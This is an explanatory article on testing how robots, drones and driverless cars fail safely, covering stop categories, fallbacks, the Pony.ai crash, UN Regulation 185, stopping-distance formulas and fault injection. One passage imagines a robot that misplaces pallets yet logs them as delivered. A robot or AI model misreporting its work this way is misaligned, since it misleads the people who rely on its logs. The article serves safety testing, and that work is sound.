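# Testing whether robots fail safely: stops, handoffs, degraded operation and the records they leave

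## What a robot does when it cannot carry on

Fail-safe behaviour is what a robot does, after a fault or in a situation it cannot handle, to keep the risk to people and property low. Testers cause such events or wait for them, then check whether the machine or a person notices the failure, whether the machine reaches a *safe state* (a condition in which it poses an acceptably low risk), whether the machine or a person can recover the situation, and whether the records show what went wrong. The subject covers factory arms, mobile and legged robots, drones, surgical robots and driverless cars. The safe state depends on the machine. Standstill is safe for most factory arms, but a drone that stops its rotors falls.

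The tests check the principle that a failure should be observable while it happens, recoverable afterwards and attributable to a cause. A *silent failure* gives no signal to the machine's monitors or to any person while it is happening. An *attributable failure* is one whose cause and sequence investigators can establish afterwards from the records. A silent failure can still be attributable if it is fully documented in the records, and a robot that visibly signals that it has stopped can leave a log from which nobody can work out why.

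### From a loose cable to a stopped robot

Suppose a mobile robot is carrying a pallet down a warehouse aisle. (OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, defines a mobile robot as a self-propelled machine that finds its own way to specified places to automate transport.) A laser scanner at the front sweeps a beam across the floor and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits, and the robot's software uses those distances to work out where the floor is clear. Halfway down the aisle, a cable works loose and the scanner stops updating.

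The loose cable is the *fault*. It leads to a *failure* when the robot no longer does what it should, in this case by driving based on an old picture. A robot can also fail with nothing broken if it leaves its *operating domain*, the conditions (places, speeds, weather, tasks) its makers designed it for.

*Detection* comes next, and the simplest check is the age of the data. Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots, treats a sensor's data as invalid once the latest timestamp is older than a set timeout. With a timeout of half a second, a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 60 centimetres before the data is treated as invalid. A *runtime monitor* is software or hardware that checks a machine in this way and raises an alarm.

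A robot may detect a fault and keep moving. Until late 2023, Nav2's collision check, the *Collision Monitor*, skipped any sensor whose data had gone stale and relied on the others. A dead scanner therefore had the same effect as a working one facing an empty aisle, since neither supplied any obstacle points. A contributor, doisyg (2023), proposed an option to stop the robot instead. The reviewer, Steve Macenski, asked when anyone would want that option switched off, and stopping became the default. An operator can still disable it for a given sensor by setting that sensor's timeout to zero, so a tester needs to check the settings on the actual robot as well as the software version. The *Collision Monitor* does a similar job to a safety scanner, but it runs on an ordinary processor, accepts any kind of sensor and is not a certified safety device.

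A robot's *fallback* is what it does when it can no longer do its task as intended. The warehouse robot might stop, or it might continue in a *degraded mode*, which means operating within stated limits after part of the system has failed. For example, it might drive slowly and use a forward camera in place of the scanner. The choice depends partly on how much distance the robot needs to stop.

### Three ways to stop, and who triggers them

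IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three *stop categories*, which differ in when the motors lose power. The descriptions below follow the robot-arm maker Universal Robots and its *Glossary*.

| Category | Motion | Power | Universal Robots uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path | Cut at once | Breached safety limits and detected faults |
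| 1 | The arm brakes under control and keeps to its path | Cut when the arm stands still | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The arm brakes under control and holds its position | Stays on | Safeguard stop |

A Category 0 stop relies least on a control system that may itself be faulty, but it is also the roughest kind of stop. In the forum post *Detecting execution collapse before hard E-stop*, a developer presenting his own monitoring tool for mobile robots says that frequent hard stops may contribute to unstable loads, stress on wheels and brakes, and trouble working out the root cause afterwards. He has a product to promote, but these effects are plausible for any robot that carries a stacked pallet.

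Stops also differ in who or what triggers them. The machine or its guarding triggers a *protective stop*, for instance when someone interrupts a light curtain or opens the door of a robot cell, while a person triggers an *emergency stop*, usually with a red button. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German social accident insurers, requires industrial robots to have a separate input for each. It allows a protective stop to be category 0 or 1, or category 2 if a safety function monitors the standstill. The guide predates the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard, so anyone applying its details should check them against the newer text.

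The stale scanner should cause a protective stop. If a worker sees the robot rolling towards a rack and hits the emergency stop first, a tester should score the run as a missed detection, even though the robot stopped. An emergency stop works only when somebody is watching and reacts in time, and Doosan Robotics' manual page *Safety-rated Stop Function* classes it as a complementary measure, not a safeguard.

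Emergency and protective stops also differ in how the robot restarts. DGUV requires a separate start command after an emergency stop, so that releasing the button cannot by itself set the machine moving. A protective stop can be easier to clear. On a Doosan arm with the right function enabled, for example, a user can resume work by pushing the arm, provided that the reference point on its tool is within the collaborative zone. The name of a stop in a log does not reliably show how it behaves, since Universal Robots also uses "protective stop" for the category 0 stop that follows a fault in the safety controls, so it is better to check what triggered the stop.

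### After the stop

A robot standing in an aisle might be waiting for a forklift, out of battery or broken, and someone needs to be told which. Nav2's *Iron to Jazzy* release notes describe a companion program that publishes what the sensors have detected, without changing the robot's speed, so that other equipment can switch on a light or sound an alarm. In the 2023 review, Alexey Merzlyakov noticed that a draft signalled a bad sensor with an empty list of detections, which the program also published in normal operation. He asked for the notice to name the failed sensor as well, and doisyg built a version that did, but found it complicated and left it for a later change. The stop notice under review reported an invalid source without identifying it, so a technician would know to go to the robot but not which part to bring.

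*Recovery* is the return to a normal or at least manageable condition. The robot may recover on its own, for example by restarting the scanner's software. Otherwise, a *handoff* transfers control or a decision from the machine to a person. That person may be in the aisle, and OSHA points out that a malfunctioning sensor creates extra hazards for workers when they step in to correct or replace it. The person may also be far away. In *remote assistance*, they advise the machine, which keeps control of its own motion. In *remote driving*, they steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle in real time.

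A driverless car that cannot continue its trip brings itself to a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable, stopped state. The term in the UN rules of 2026 is "mitigated risk condition". If the car stops in a live traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, the stop is called an *immobilisation*.

The robot's *record* of a failure comes from an *event recorder*, a device or file that keeps time-stamped data about what a machine sensed, decided and did. For the warehouse robot, a useful record would hold the time of the last good scan, the speed at that moment, the time the monitor raised its alarm, the stop command and the software version. An engineer can use these to tell whether the cause was a loose cable, a crashed program or a timeout set to zero. The last step is a *report*, in which the warehouse tells the manufacturer, or a company tells a regulator, what happened.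 Unless someone saw the failure, the report can be no more precise than the record.

### Fail-silent parts and silent failures

Engineers call a component *fail-silent* if it produces no output when it fails, rather than wrong output, and they often want this. The scanner with the loose cable behaves this way. Its data stop, the timeout expires, and the robot detects the loss within half a second.

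Now suppose the cable is fine but the scanner's software has hung, so that it keeps sending the last good scan with fresh timestamps. The timeout never expires. The result is a silent failure in which the robot keeps receiving a picture of an empty aisle, no alarm sounds, and the person at the fleet console sees normal progress. *Detecting execution collapse before hard E-stop* makes the same point about wheels: a timeout detects missing data, but not speed commands that keep arriving while the robot's measured motion no longer matches them. Detecting a mismatch requires a second source of data to compare against.

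A machine with a fail-silent part can still have silent failures. Under Nav2's older behaviour, the scanner correctly stopped sending data when it failed, but the collision check treated the missing data as an absence of obstacles.

There is some measured evidence on how much an explicit error message matters, though it comes from software without a body. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected faults into tasks performed by language-model agents, which are programs that call other software tools to complete a task. Detection rates for three kinds of fault were within about a point of one another, but the rate for a fault that arrived without an error message was 32 points lower. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) traced 22 incidents in a single agent system in continuous use. Incident latency ranged from 13 hours to 60 days. People looking at the system's output found about 70%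 of the problems, and unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code) found almost none. I would not apply any of these numbers to a forklift, but they fit the scanner case, where the outcome depends on whether the fault produces something that a monitor was built to look for.

Robots that run on learned models make this harder. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews work on machines driven by *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In its example, also set in a warehouse aisle, a robot is told to "move to the target pallet" while its map is out of date or a pallet blocks its view. The model proposes a shortcut. A filter for harmful instructions lets the shortcut through because the instruction is harmless. The low-level controller accepts the speed command because it treats the map as valid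 input. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop but has only 0.8 metres of clearance it can rely on. Every check has worked as designed, but none of them tested whether the map was good enough to act on.

Or writes the definition as an indicator, F, which equals 1 when

decision = authorise, and (M = 0 or V = 0).

M is 1 if the action is acceptable given the true state of the world, and V is 1 if the evidence available at the time was sufficient to commit to it. The action counts as a failure if either value is 0. A robot that drives blind through an aisle that happens to be empty has M = 1 and V = 0, so it fails even though it hit nothing and delivered its pallet. The formula has no term for whether anyone noticed, so it also covers a robot that drives on blind with its warning lamp lit. That failure would not be silent in the narrower sense of giving no signal.

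The model's confidence is no substitute for V. Drawing on earlier research on calibration, Or argues that a confidence score describes the model's internal computation, and that a model working from a wrong map can be confident and wrong. The paper is a literature review with no new experiments, and it appeared under the name of STATE16, a company Or heads. By the paper's own account, its case would be weaker if benchmarks showed that confidence scores, low-level safety filters or instruction filters, each used alone, consistently prevented silent failures across different machines.

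### Two robots with the same success rate

Suppose two warehouse robots make 100 deliveries each, and each succeeds 95 times. In each of its other five runs, robot A stops, lights its lamp and sends the supervisor the name of the failed part. Robot B instead sets the pallet down in the wrong bay each time and logs it as delivered.

Robots A and B each put 95 of 100 pallets in the right bays, so a tester who counts the pallets scores both at 95%. But A logs 95 deliveries and B logs 100, so a manager who relies on the logs would rate B higher, even though B is the worse machine. All of A's logged deliveries are real, while five of B's are not, and finding those five lost pallets could mean checking every bay. A's failures require five visits from a technician. The harm from B's failures depends on what was on the pallets and how long it takes someone to notice they are missing.

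Retries can further inflate the success rate. A robot that clips a rack, backs off and gets through on its second attempt still counts as a success. Failure-First, a small research project, lists hidden retries among the behaviours that developers should treat as safety defects. Its *Draft Standards Language* calls for evaluators to judge safety over time and interaction, "not solely by task success". No standards body has adopted the draft, so its authority rests only on its reasoning.

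Robot-learning researchers still rely heavily on success rates. One system in Or's review raised its success rate on real robots from 61.7% to 91.7%, but these figures don't show what happened in the runs that failed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) finds that newer benchmarks are shifting towards recording what goes wrong during execution, and says this data is needed to test whether a robot can avoid failures or recover from them.

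Counting announcements alone would also be a mistake, since a robot that calls for help on every run reports every problem but never finishes a task. *Or* therefore measures both the share of invalid actions in which the safety layer intervenes and the share of valid actions that it interrupts. It also checks whether the intervention came before the robot was committed to moving.

Ordinary runs provide little data for any of these measures. A hundred deliveries gave five failures per robot, and perhaps none involved the scanner. Testers get more data from *fault injection*, which means causing a fault on purpose to observe the response. The warehouse robot needs at least two such trials, one in which the tester unplugs the scanner and another in which the tester feeds the robot an old scan with fresh timestamps.

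## Choosing a fallback and measuring the stop

When a tester unplugs the warehouse robot's scanner, the robot should simply stop and wait, because it is on a flat floor. Many other machines have no such simple fallback. An engineer choosing a fallback starts from what still works after the failure (power, brakes, sensors, computing, a link to a person) and works out which states the machine can still reach. A car that has lost its steering can't pull onto the shoulder, even if that would be safer.

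Getting to each of those states carries a risk, and so does staying there:

total risk = risk of the manoeuvre + (risk per minute in the end state × minutes until help arrives)

If a car loses a main sensor on a motorway, the safer place to stop depends on how quickly a person can get it moving again. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving to the shoulder carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision and stopping in the lane carries a 1 in 100,000 chance. Each minute the car is stopped then adds a 1 in 20,000 chance that somebody hits it in the lane, against 1 in a million on the shoulder. The shoulder becomes the safer choice once help takes longer than about two minutes.

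The table gives typical choices for six machines. No standard prescribes them in this form, and a different failure in the same machine may need a different fallback.

| Machine | Failure | Fallback | Hazard the fallback creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Two position sensors on one joint disagree | Category 0 stop | The arm leaves its path, its gripper may drop the part, and its brakes may hold it against a person it has pinned |
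| Mobile robot | The front scanner's data go stale | Controlled protective stop | The stacked load topples, or the robot blocks an aisle or a fire exit |
| Legged robot | A motor in one leg overheats | Crouch under power, then cut the power | The body comes down on someone close by, or the weak leg gives way on the way down |
| Drone | The radio link drops | Hover for a set time, climb to a set height, fly back and land | The drone flies without supervision and may hit an obstacle, an aircraft or a person at the landing spot |
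| Surgical robot | An arm loses its position signal while its grasper holds tissue | Freeze the arm and keep the grip until the surgeon releases it by hand | The tissue tears if the patient moves, and a release at the wrong moment can cause bleeding |
| Car in a fast lane | The main computer fails | A backup computer slows the car and steers it to the shoulder or, if it can't, stops in the lane with hazard lights on | Following traffic hits the slowing car, or the car changes lanes with fewer working sensors |

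A tester can use the last column as a list of trials. For the factory arm, the tester checks that a colleague can release the brakes by hand and free somebody the arm has pinned. For the drone, the tester cuts the link with a tall obstacle on the straight line home, then cuts it again with satellite positioning switched off, because a drone that can't determine its position can't fly back and has to land where it is.

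A hard stop in traffic carries its own risk for a driverless car. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a study in which 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, though that doesn't prove that the cars braked without good reason.

### Machines that fall when the power goes

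A stop button that only cuts the power makes a two-legged robot fall, because its motors must keep correcting its balance. A wheeled robot or a bolted-down arm stays up without power. If a 60-kilogram humanoid's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, lowering it to floor level releases about 530 joules. In free fall, the centre of mass would reach the floor in less than half a second, at 4.2 metres per second. Four-legged robots are usually lower and more stable, but they also collapse if their joints go limp.

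Emergency stops may be category 0, which cuts the power at once, or category 1, which lets a legged robot use its motors to crouch or sit and cuts the power once the body rests on the floor. A category 1 stop takes longer and relies on legs, sensors and balance software, any of which may be the part that has failed. A legged robot therefore also needs a plan for an uncontrolled fall, which in practice means keeping people out of the area where it could land.

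A tester can measure that area by making the robot fall on purpose, using a dummy load or an expendable prototype if necessary. The trials should include stops in mid-stride, on stairs, with a box in the robot's arms and with one leg disabled. In each trial the tester marks the furthest point any part of the robot reaches. A robot 1.7 metres tall that topples stiffly reaches about 1.7 metres from its feet, and further if it was walking.

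The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It was a working draft in 2025. Requirements can change between drafts, so a buyer who hears that a humanoid "meets ISO 25785-1" should look up the standard's current stage in ISO's catalogue and ask which draft the maker used.

ISO 10218:2025 doesn't fill the gap, because it was written around machines that stay upright without power. It is still the standard to use for the factory arm in the table. ISO published this edition early in 2025, with one part for industrial robots and another for the cells and applications built around them. It includes earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, and it specifies in more detail than the 2011 edition how reliable individual safety functions must be.

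### The Pony.ai crash of October 2021

Switching off can also be the wrong response for a driverless car. On 28 October 2021, a test car from the developer Pony.ai was driving in Fremont, California. According to AI Business' *Pony.ai recalls autonomous driving software*, the car was a Hyundai Kona with no human safety operator, and it had just turned right.

Pony.ai gives its own account of the crash in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The software was running a diagnostic check on the car's location. Computers store most fractions approximately, so two calculations of the same position can differ by a tiny amount. The check treated a harmless difference of this kind as a real discrepancy in the car's position and shut down the automated driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it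 into a small street sign on the median. Nobody was hurt.

The filing doesn't give the car's speed. At 5 metres per second, it could roll up to 12.5 metres in two and a half seconds, enough to cross a lane if the wheels were still turned.

Pony.ai corrected the check that evening and updated the software in its cars the next day. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA later asked for a formal defect report and that the company recalled three driving systems, which the agency called the "first recall of an automated driving system". California suspended the company's permit for driverless tests.

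The remedy described in the filing changes how the diagnostic check treats rounding errors, with no mention of a change to what the car does after the driving system shuts down. If that response stayed the same, a real location fault in the same turn would have led to the same collision. The false alarm was a software bug, but the more serious weakness was that a location alarm, true or false, left a moving car with no driver.

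A better fallback was available in principle. A car whose position estimate becomes unreliable can usually still measure its speed and steering angle. It also has a stored path, planned a second or two earlier and classified as clear, which it can follow while braking. California's April 2026 rules, as the California State Assembly summarises them, require manufacturers to describe how the system reaches a minimal risk condition and how the vehicle comes to a controlled stop if a failure prevents that. The obvious test is to kill the driving software mid-turn on a closed track and see where the car stops.

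### A simple controller behind a complex one

In Pony.ai's account, nothing took over when the driving system shut down. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, always has a second controller ready to take over. A complex controller, which may be a neural network whose behaviour nobody can prove safe, runs the machine most of the time. The backup is a simple controller that does so little (braking in a straight line or holding a hover, for example) that engineers can verify it thoroughly. A monitor switches control between the two. Aviation engineers call the wider family of such methods *runtime assurance*, and ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes how to build them.

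The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The decision depends on R, the set of states from which the simple controller can always bring the machine to safety. For a robot approaching a wall, R contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves room to brake. At each clock tick, the monitor checks whether any command the complex controller might give before the next tick could take the machine out of R. If so, the simple controller takes over immediately. Waiting until the machine has left R would be too late, because the simple controller could no longer guarantee its safety.

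The distance at which the monitor switches needs to allow for the complex controller speeding up before the brakes take hold. Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and 0.2 seconds can pass between a check and the moment the brakes take hold. At constant speed, it rolls 0.24 metres during the delay and needs another 0.72 metres to brake, for a total of 0.96 metres. If the controller accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared during the delay, the robot reaches 1.3 metres per second and needs 1.10 metres in all. A monitor set to switch at 0.96 metres from an obstacle would therefore sometimes act 14 centimetres too late.

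The main advantage is that the safety argument no longer depends on the complex controller. A tester can replace it with a program that sends the worst possible commands, such as full speed towards the nearest rack, and the robot should still never hit anything. This is a much harsher and quicker test than waiting for a well-trained model to make a mistake. The tester should also crash the complex controller, delay its commands, and force a switch to the simple controller while the robot is taking a curve at top speed, because the simple controller has to cope with however the robot is moving when the switch happens.

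The guarantee still depends on the monitor having accurate data about the machine's state. With the outdated map in Or's warehouse example, the monitor would have calculated that there was plenty of room and never triggered the verified brake. It therefore needs its own source of data, at least for the few quantities that define R. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) gives examples of limits that can trigger a fallback, including speed, force, minimum stopping distance and stability margin. A machine can measure most of these without interpreting the scene around it.

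If R is too small, the monitor makes the robot brake for obstacles it could have passed, and its owner will be tempted to loosen the limits. A robot that returns control to the complex controller as soon as it is back inside R may switch back and forth several times a second, so designers usually require a clear margin or a short wait first. For a legged robot, even the simple controller has to keep the robot balanced, which makes it far harder to verify than a brake.

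### Carrying on with limits

Some failures don't require a robot to stop. A robot with a dead scanner and a working camera might finish its delivery in a degraded mode, if its maker has worked out the limits in advance. The speed limit comes from the same braking calculation. Suppose the camera reliably detects obstacles only within 0.8 metres and the robot takes 0.4 seconds to react. At 1.2 metres per second the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop, which is beyond the camera's reliable range. At 0.9 metres per second it needs 0.77 metres, so its speed limit is about 0.9 metres per second. Other limits might cover the load, the areas the robot may enter, reversing, and whether people may be present.

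How long a degraded mode may last depends mainly on what happens if a second part fails. Suppose a car is running on its backup computer and has no further backup. If such computers fail once in 10,000 hours, the chance of a failure during a two-minute drive to the next exit is about 1 in 300,000. Over an eight-hour shift it is 1 in 1,250, so the backup can be adequate for leaving the motorway but not for finishing the shift.

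Airlines use minimum equipment lists, which state what may be broken when an aircraft takes off and for how long. Under the usual US scheme, many items fall into classes that allow 3, 10 or 120 days for repair. Robot makers could use similar lists. Without a repair deadline, a warehouse will tend to keep a slow robot in service for months because it still delivers pallets.

A degraded mode should end when someone has repaired the fault and checked the repair, when the permitted time runs out, when a second fault occurs, or when the machine leaves the conditions under which the limits were safe. A tester can trigger each of these. Restarting the robot partway through the permitted time is also useful, because a timer held only in memory may reset and let the robot run for too long. The tester should also try to exceed each limit, for instance by ordering a slowed robot to go faster.

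### UN Regulation 185 and where a car may stop

A driverless car that can't continue, even in a limited way, has to reach a minimal risk condition. UN Regulation 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, contains the new international rules on this. The UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted it at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, and it covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some small four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

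The regulation isn't in force yet, and the earliest likely date is around 30 January 2027. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation is considered adopted under that agreement and enters into force on the same date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of roughly one month.

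According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance, the regulation specifies when a vehicle must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition" but not the route it takes or its final position. Under the proposal, the vehicle is expected to end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. It could stop in the lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking spot. A car can therefore reach the condition by stopping in a live lane or by parking itself, although the risks to its occupants are very different.

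A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, discusses five events that can make such a stop necessary: a collision, a fault, a remote command that ends automated driving, an exit from the operating domain, or a person's failure to take over. It also treats the definition of the condition as an open question. A tester can use the five causes as a minimum set of cases, because a car that handles a sensor fault well might still have no good response to sudden fog that takes it outside its operating domain.

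The rules also distinguish features that rely on a *fallback user*, a person in the vehicle who must be ready to drive, from features that don't. Draft guidance had suggested that a lower standard could apply to features without a fallback user. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering society SAE, rejects this and holds that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location, in line with traffic rules, after leaving the operating domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a separate proposal to drop an explanation of how the two kinds might differ, because the experts had not fully explored the question and wanted to leave it for the next phase of work.

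SAE's *ADS* (2026) also points out that the April draft would require manufacturers to report a failure to reach the condition, but not a vehicle that reaches it in an unsafe place, and that the regulation doesn't define such a place. The final text may differ, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* lists the fallback requirements among the passages changed for the June version. Anyone testing a car against the regulation should use that version and add their own definition of an unsafe place, such as a railway crossing, a tunnel, a blind bend or the path of an emergency vehicle.

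More generally, the regulation contains few numbers for testers to use. GlobalAutoRegs reports that its drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. That is reasonable for a rule that has to cover both buses and small delivery vehicles, but two competent test houses could use different pass marks for the same fallback. Another British paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identified requirements in the regulation that have no specific assessment.

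Even staying put can be hard to specify. An early 2026 draft of the sister regulation for countries outside the UN approval system called for a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that this seems to assume an agent will be nearby, when emergency response times vary widely. Moving too soon can be worse. In October 2023, a Cruise car stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet.

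### Timing the stop

Every fallback takes time, and people nearby are at risk until it is finished. For a factory arm behind a light barrier, timing should start when a hand or body breaks the beam and end when the last dangerous movement stops. That includes the movement of a spinning tool or a closing gripper, which can continue after the arm has stopped.

A common error is to start timing the stop too late. Suppose the light barrier takes 0.03 seconds to respond, the safety controller 0.02 seconds and the arm 0.45 seconds. The total is 0.50 seconds, but if the robot's log begins only when the stop command reaches it, the log will show 0.45. Testers avoid this by using an external instrument that breaks the beam and records the arm's position on the same clock. They should record stopping distance as well as time and, for a category 0 stop, how far the arm strays from its path.

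Stopping time and distance depend heavily on the arm's load, speed and position. A heavy part at the end of an outstretched arm takes longest to stop, particularly on the way down, where gravity works against the brakes. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 called for manufacturers to publish stopping data at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum load, speed and reach, for the three joints that move the arm furthest. Those data are a good starting point, but they describe a new robot without the customer's gripper, cables and settings. An integrator should measure the stop from the worst movement in the real program, and from the worst movement a fault could cause if nothing limits the arm to its program.

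Other machines need different test conditions. A mobile robot should carry its heaviest load and its tallest one, which may not be the same, and brake on the steepest ramp and the dustiest floor in the building. Speed matters most, because braking distance grows with its square. Some electric vehicles brake by feeding energy back into the battery, and a full battery can't take much more, so a robot may brake differently just after charging. A drone needs trials in wind and with a low battery, and a car needs them on wet roads, on curves and with worn tyres.

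One run isn't enough to measure stopping time. A common practice is to make ten runs and use the larger of the slowest result and the average plus three standard deviations. If ten runs average 0.479 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.007, the average plus three standard deviations is 0.5 seconds. A large spread is also a finding, because a brake in good order should stop the same load in nearly the same time on each run.

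### How far away people must be

ISO 13855 turns the stopping time into a distance. Under its older, widely used formula, a light barrier must stand at least this far from the hazard:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total stopping time, and C is an allowance for how far a person can reach past the barrier before it detects them. In the 2024 edition, the formula is S = K × T + D_DS + Z, where D_DS is the reach allowance and Z adds distance for anything else the application requires, such as sensor measurement error. When Z is zero, the two versions give the same distance for the same reach allowance.

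The standard uses an approach speed of 1,600 millimetres per second for walking. With a stopping time of 0.5 seconds and an allowance of 850 millimetres, the required distance is 1,600 × 0.5 + 850 = 1,650 millimetres. If the brakes wear and the stopping time rises to 0.65 seconds, the required distance becomes 1,600 × 0.65 + 850 = 1,890 millimetres. A barrier bolted to the floor at 1,650 millimetres is then 240 millimetres too close, and a person who walks in can reach the arm 0.15 seconds before it stops. There may be no alarm, because the barrier works, the stop command arrives and the arm stops, so the change can be found only by measuring the stopping time.

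Universal Robots' *Testing Stopping Performance* recommends periodic tests for this reason and warns that longer stopping times may require changes to the safeguards or the installation. The owner can repair the brakes, move the barrier or slow the robot down. The company exempts robots protected by their built-in limits on stopping time or distance, because the robot then monitors these continuously. That exemption makes sense for the arm but shouldn't extend to a light barrier or a relay from another manufacturer, because the arm can't measure their delays.

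How often to test the stop depends on how fast it is getting worse and how much margin there is. If the barrier stands at 1,730 millimetres instead of 1,650, the extra 80 millimetres allow for another 0.05 seconds of stopping time. If the stopping time grows by 0.01 seconds each quarter, that margin lasts five quarters, so a yearly test is frequent enough to detect the problem in time, but a test every two years isn't. Without a record of how the stopping time has changed, a yearly test is a reasonable start, with an extra one after a collision, a brake repair, a new gripper, a heavier product or a change to the safety settings.

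The formula assumes that the machine stays where it is. If a robot drives towards a person who is walking towards it, its own movement has to be added. The warehouse robot, travelling at 1.2 metres per second, takes 1.4 seconds to stop, including a 0.2-second delay and 1.2 seconds of braking. In that time the person covers 2.24 metres and the robot covers 0.96 metres, so they need 3.2 metres between them before any allowance for reach. Makers of driverless trucks often size the scanner's protective field to the truck's own stopping distance. This protects someone who is standing still, but doesn't guarantee that the truck will stop before it meets someone who walks into its path. A test with a stationary dummy won't show whether the field is large enough for a walking person.

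### Whether the stop circuit will work when needed

All of this assumes the stop command arrives. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades how likely that is in five *performance levels*. The designer rates the risk by how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid it. That rating determines the performance level the safety function needs.

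| Performance level | Average rate of dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ |

A *dangerous failure* here is one that would prevent the stop from working. Level d is common for robot arms, and the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made it the default, together with a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function. The level a circuit achieves depends on that structure, on how long its parts last, on how well it resists faults that hit both channels at once, and on its *diagnostic coverage*. This last quantity is the share of dangerous failures that the circuit detects by itself:

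diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

The standard calls coverage below 60% "none", 60% to 90% "low", 90% to 99% "medium" and 99% or more "high". Failures outside that coverage are silent, so the circuit appears to work until someone needs it.

Periodic tests are meant to find those failures. If a single channel has one dangerous failure per million hours and diagnostic coverage is 90%, undetected failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. With yearly tests (every 8,760 hours), an undetected failure lasts half a year on average, so the chance that the channel has one at a random moment is about 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 1 in 2,300. With only 60% coverage, the chance rises to about 1 in 570. Monthly tests reduce it to about 1 in 6,800 for that weaker channel, which is better than the channel with 90% coverage and yearly tests. Frequent manual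 tests can therefore make up for weak diagnostics if people carry them out and the tests can detect the faults in question.

More diagnostics are not always better, as the Pony.ai crash showed. Every additional check can raise a false alarm. On a fenced-off robot arm, a false alarm halts production for a few minutes, but on a moving car it starts a manoeuvre with its own risks. A tester should therefore count false stops as well as missed ones, and judge each by what the machine does next.

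A performance level also doesn't measure the strength of the brakes. A level d circuit can reliably send its command to a worn brake that needs 0.65 seconds to stop the robot instead of 0.5, so the circuit test and the stopping-time test can't replace each other.

Many periodic tests of the circuit can miss a fault. An emergency stop button usually opens two separate channels, either of which can stop the robot. If a contact in one channel has welded shut, pressing the button still stops the robot through the other, and a technician who only watches the arm will record a pass. The controller should detect that the two channels disagree, but that function needs testing too. A better test opens one channel at a time and checks that the robot stops, that the controller reports the mismatch, and that the robot can't restart until someone has dealt with it.

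## Testing whether failures are noticed

A technician can test an emergency stop by opening one of its channels and checking whether the controller reports the mismatch. This is a small fault injection, and the same procedure works for a whole robot. The tester lists the faults the robot could meet, causes one at a chosen moment in its task, and records whether the failure became visible, when, and to whom. The most useful faults to inject are those that leave the robot looking normal, because people can notice a fall without a monitor.

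### Causing the fault

For each fault, the tester needs a way to cause it and some idea of what evidence could expose it.

| Fault | How to cause it | What still looks normal | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera | Repeat one frame with fresh timestamps | Sharpness, frame rate and timestamps | The joints have moved but the picture hasn't changed |
| Delayed image | Hold every frame back by a fixed time | The picture changes as the robot moves | The gripper appears where it was a moment ago |
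| Slipping grip | Lower the grip force, or use a heavier and smoother object | The gripper reports that it has closed | The fingers close further than the object's width |
| Jammed joint | Lock the joint in a simulator, or have the controller of a real arm hold it still | The model's commands | The joint's position sensor doesn't follow the commands |
| Lost link | Block messages in one direction at a time | The last status on the console | The age of the last message, checked at both ends |
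| Wrong map | Load an old map or move a rack | The planned route looks clear | The scanner's distances don't match the map |

The lost link needs two trials, one for each direction. If the robot's messages don't reach the console, the robot keeps driving while the supervisor sees an old status. When the console's messages don't reach the robot, the supervisor sees the current status but can't send a stop command that will arrive.

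The result can depend heavily on when the tester injects the fault. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) disabled cameras on two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. π0.5 completed 21% of its tasks when its wrist camera went black at the start of a run, and 77% when the camera went black just after the gripper had closed. A tester who tried only the later failure would think the robot copes fairly well without that camera.

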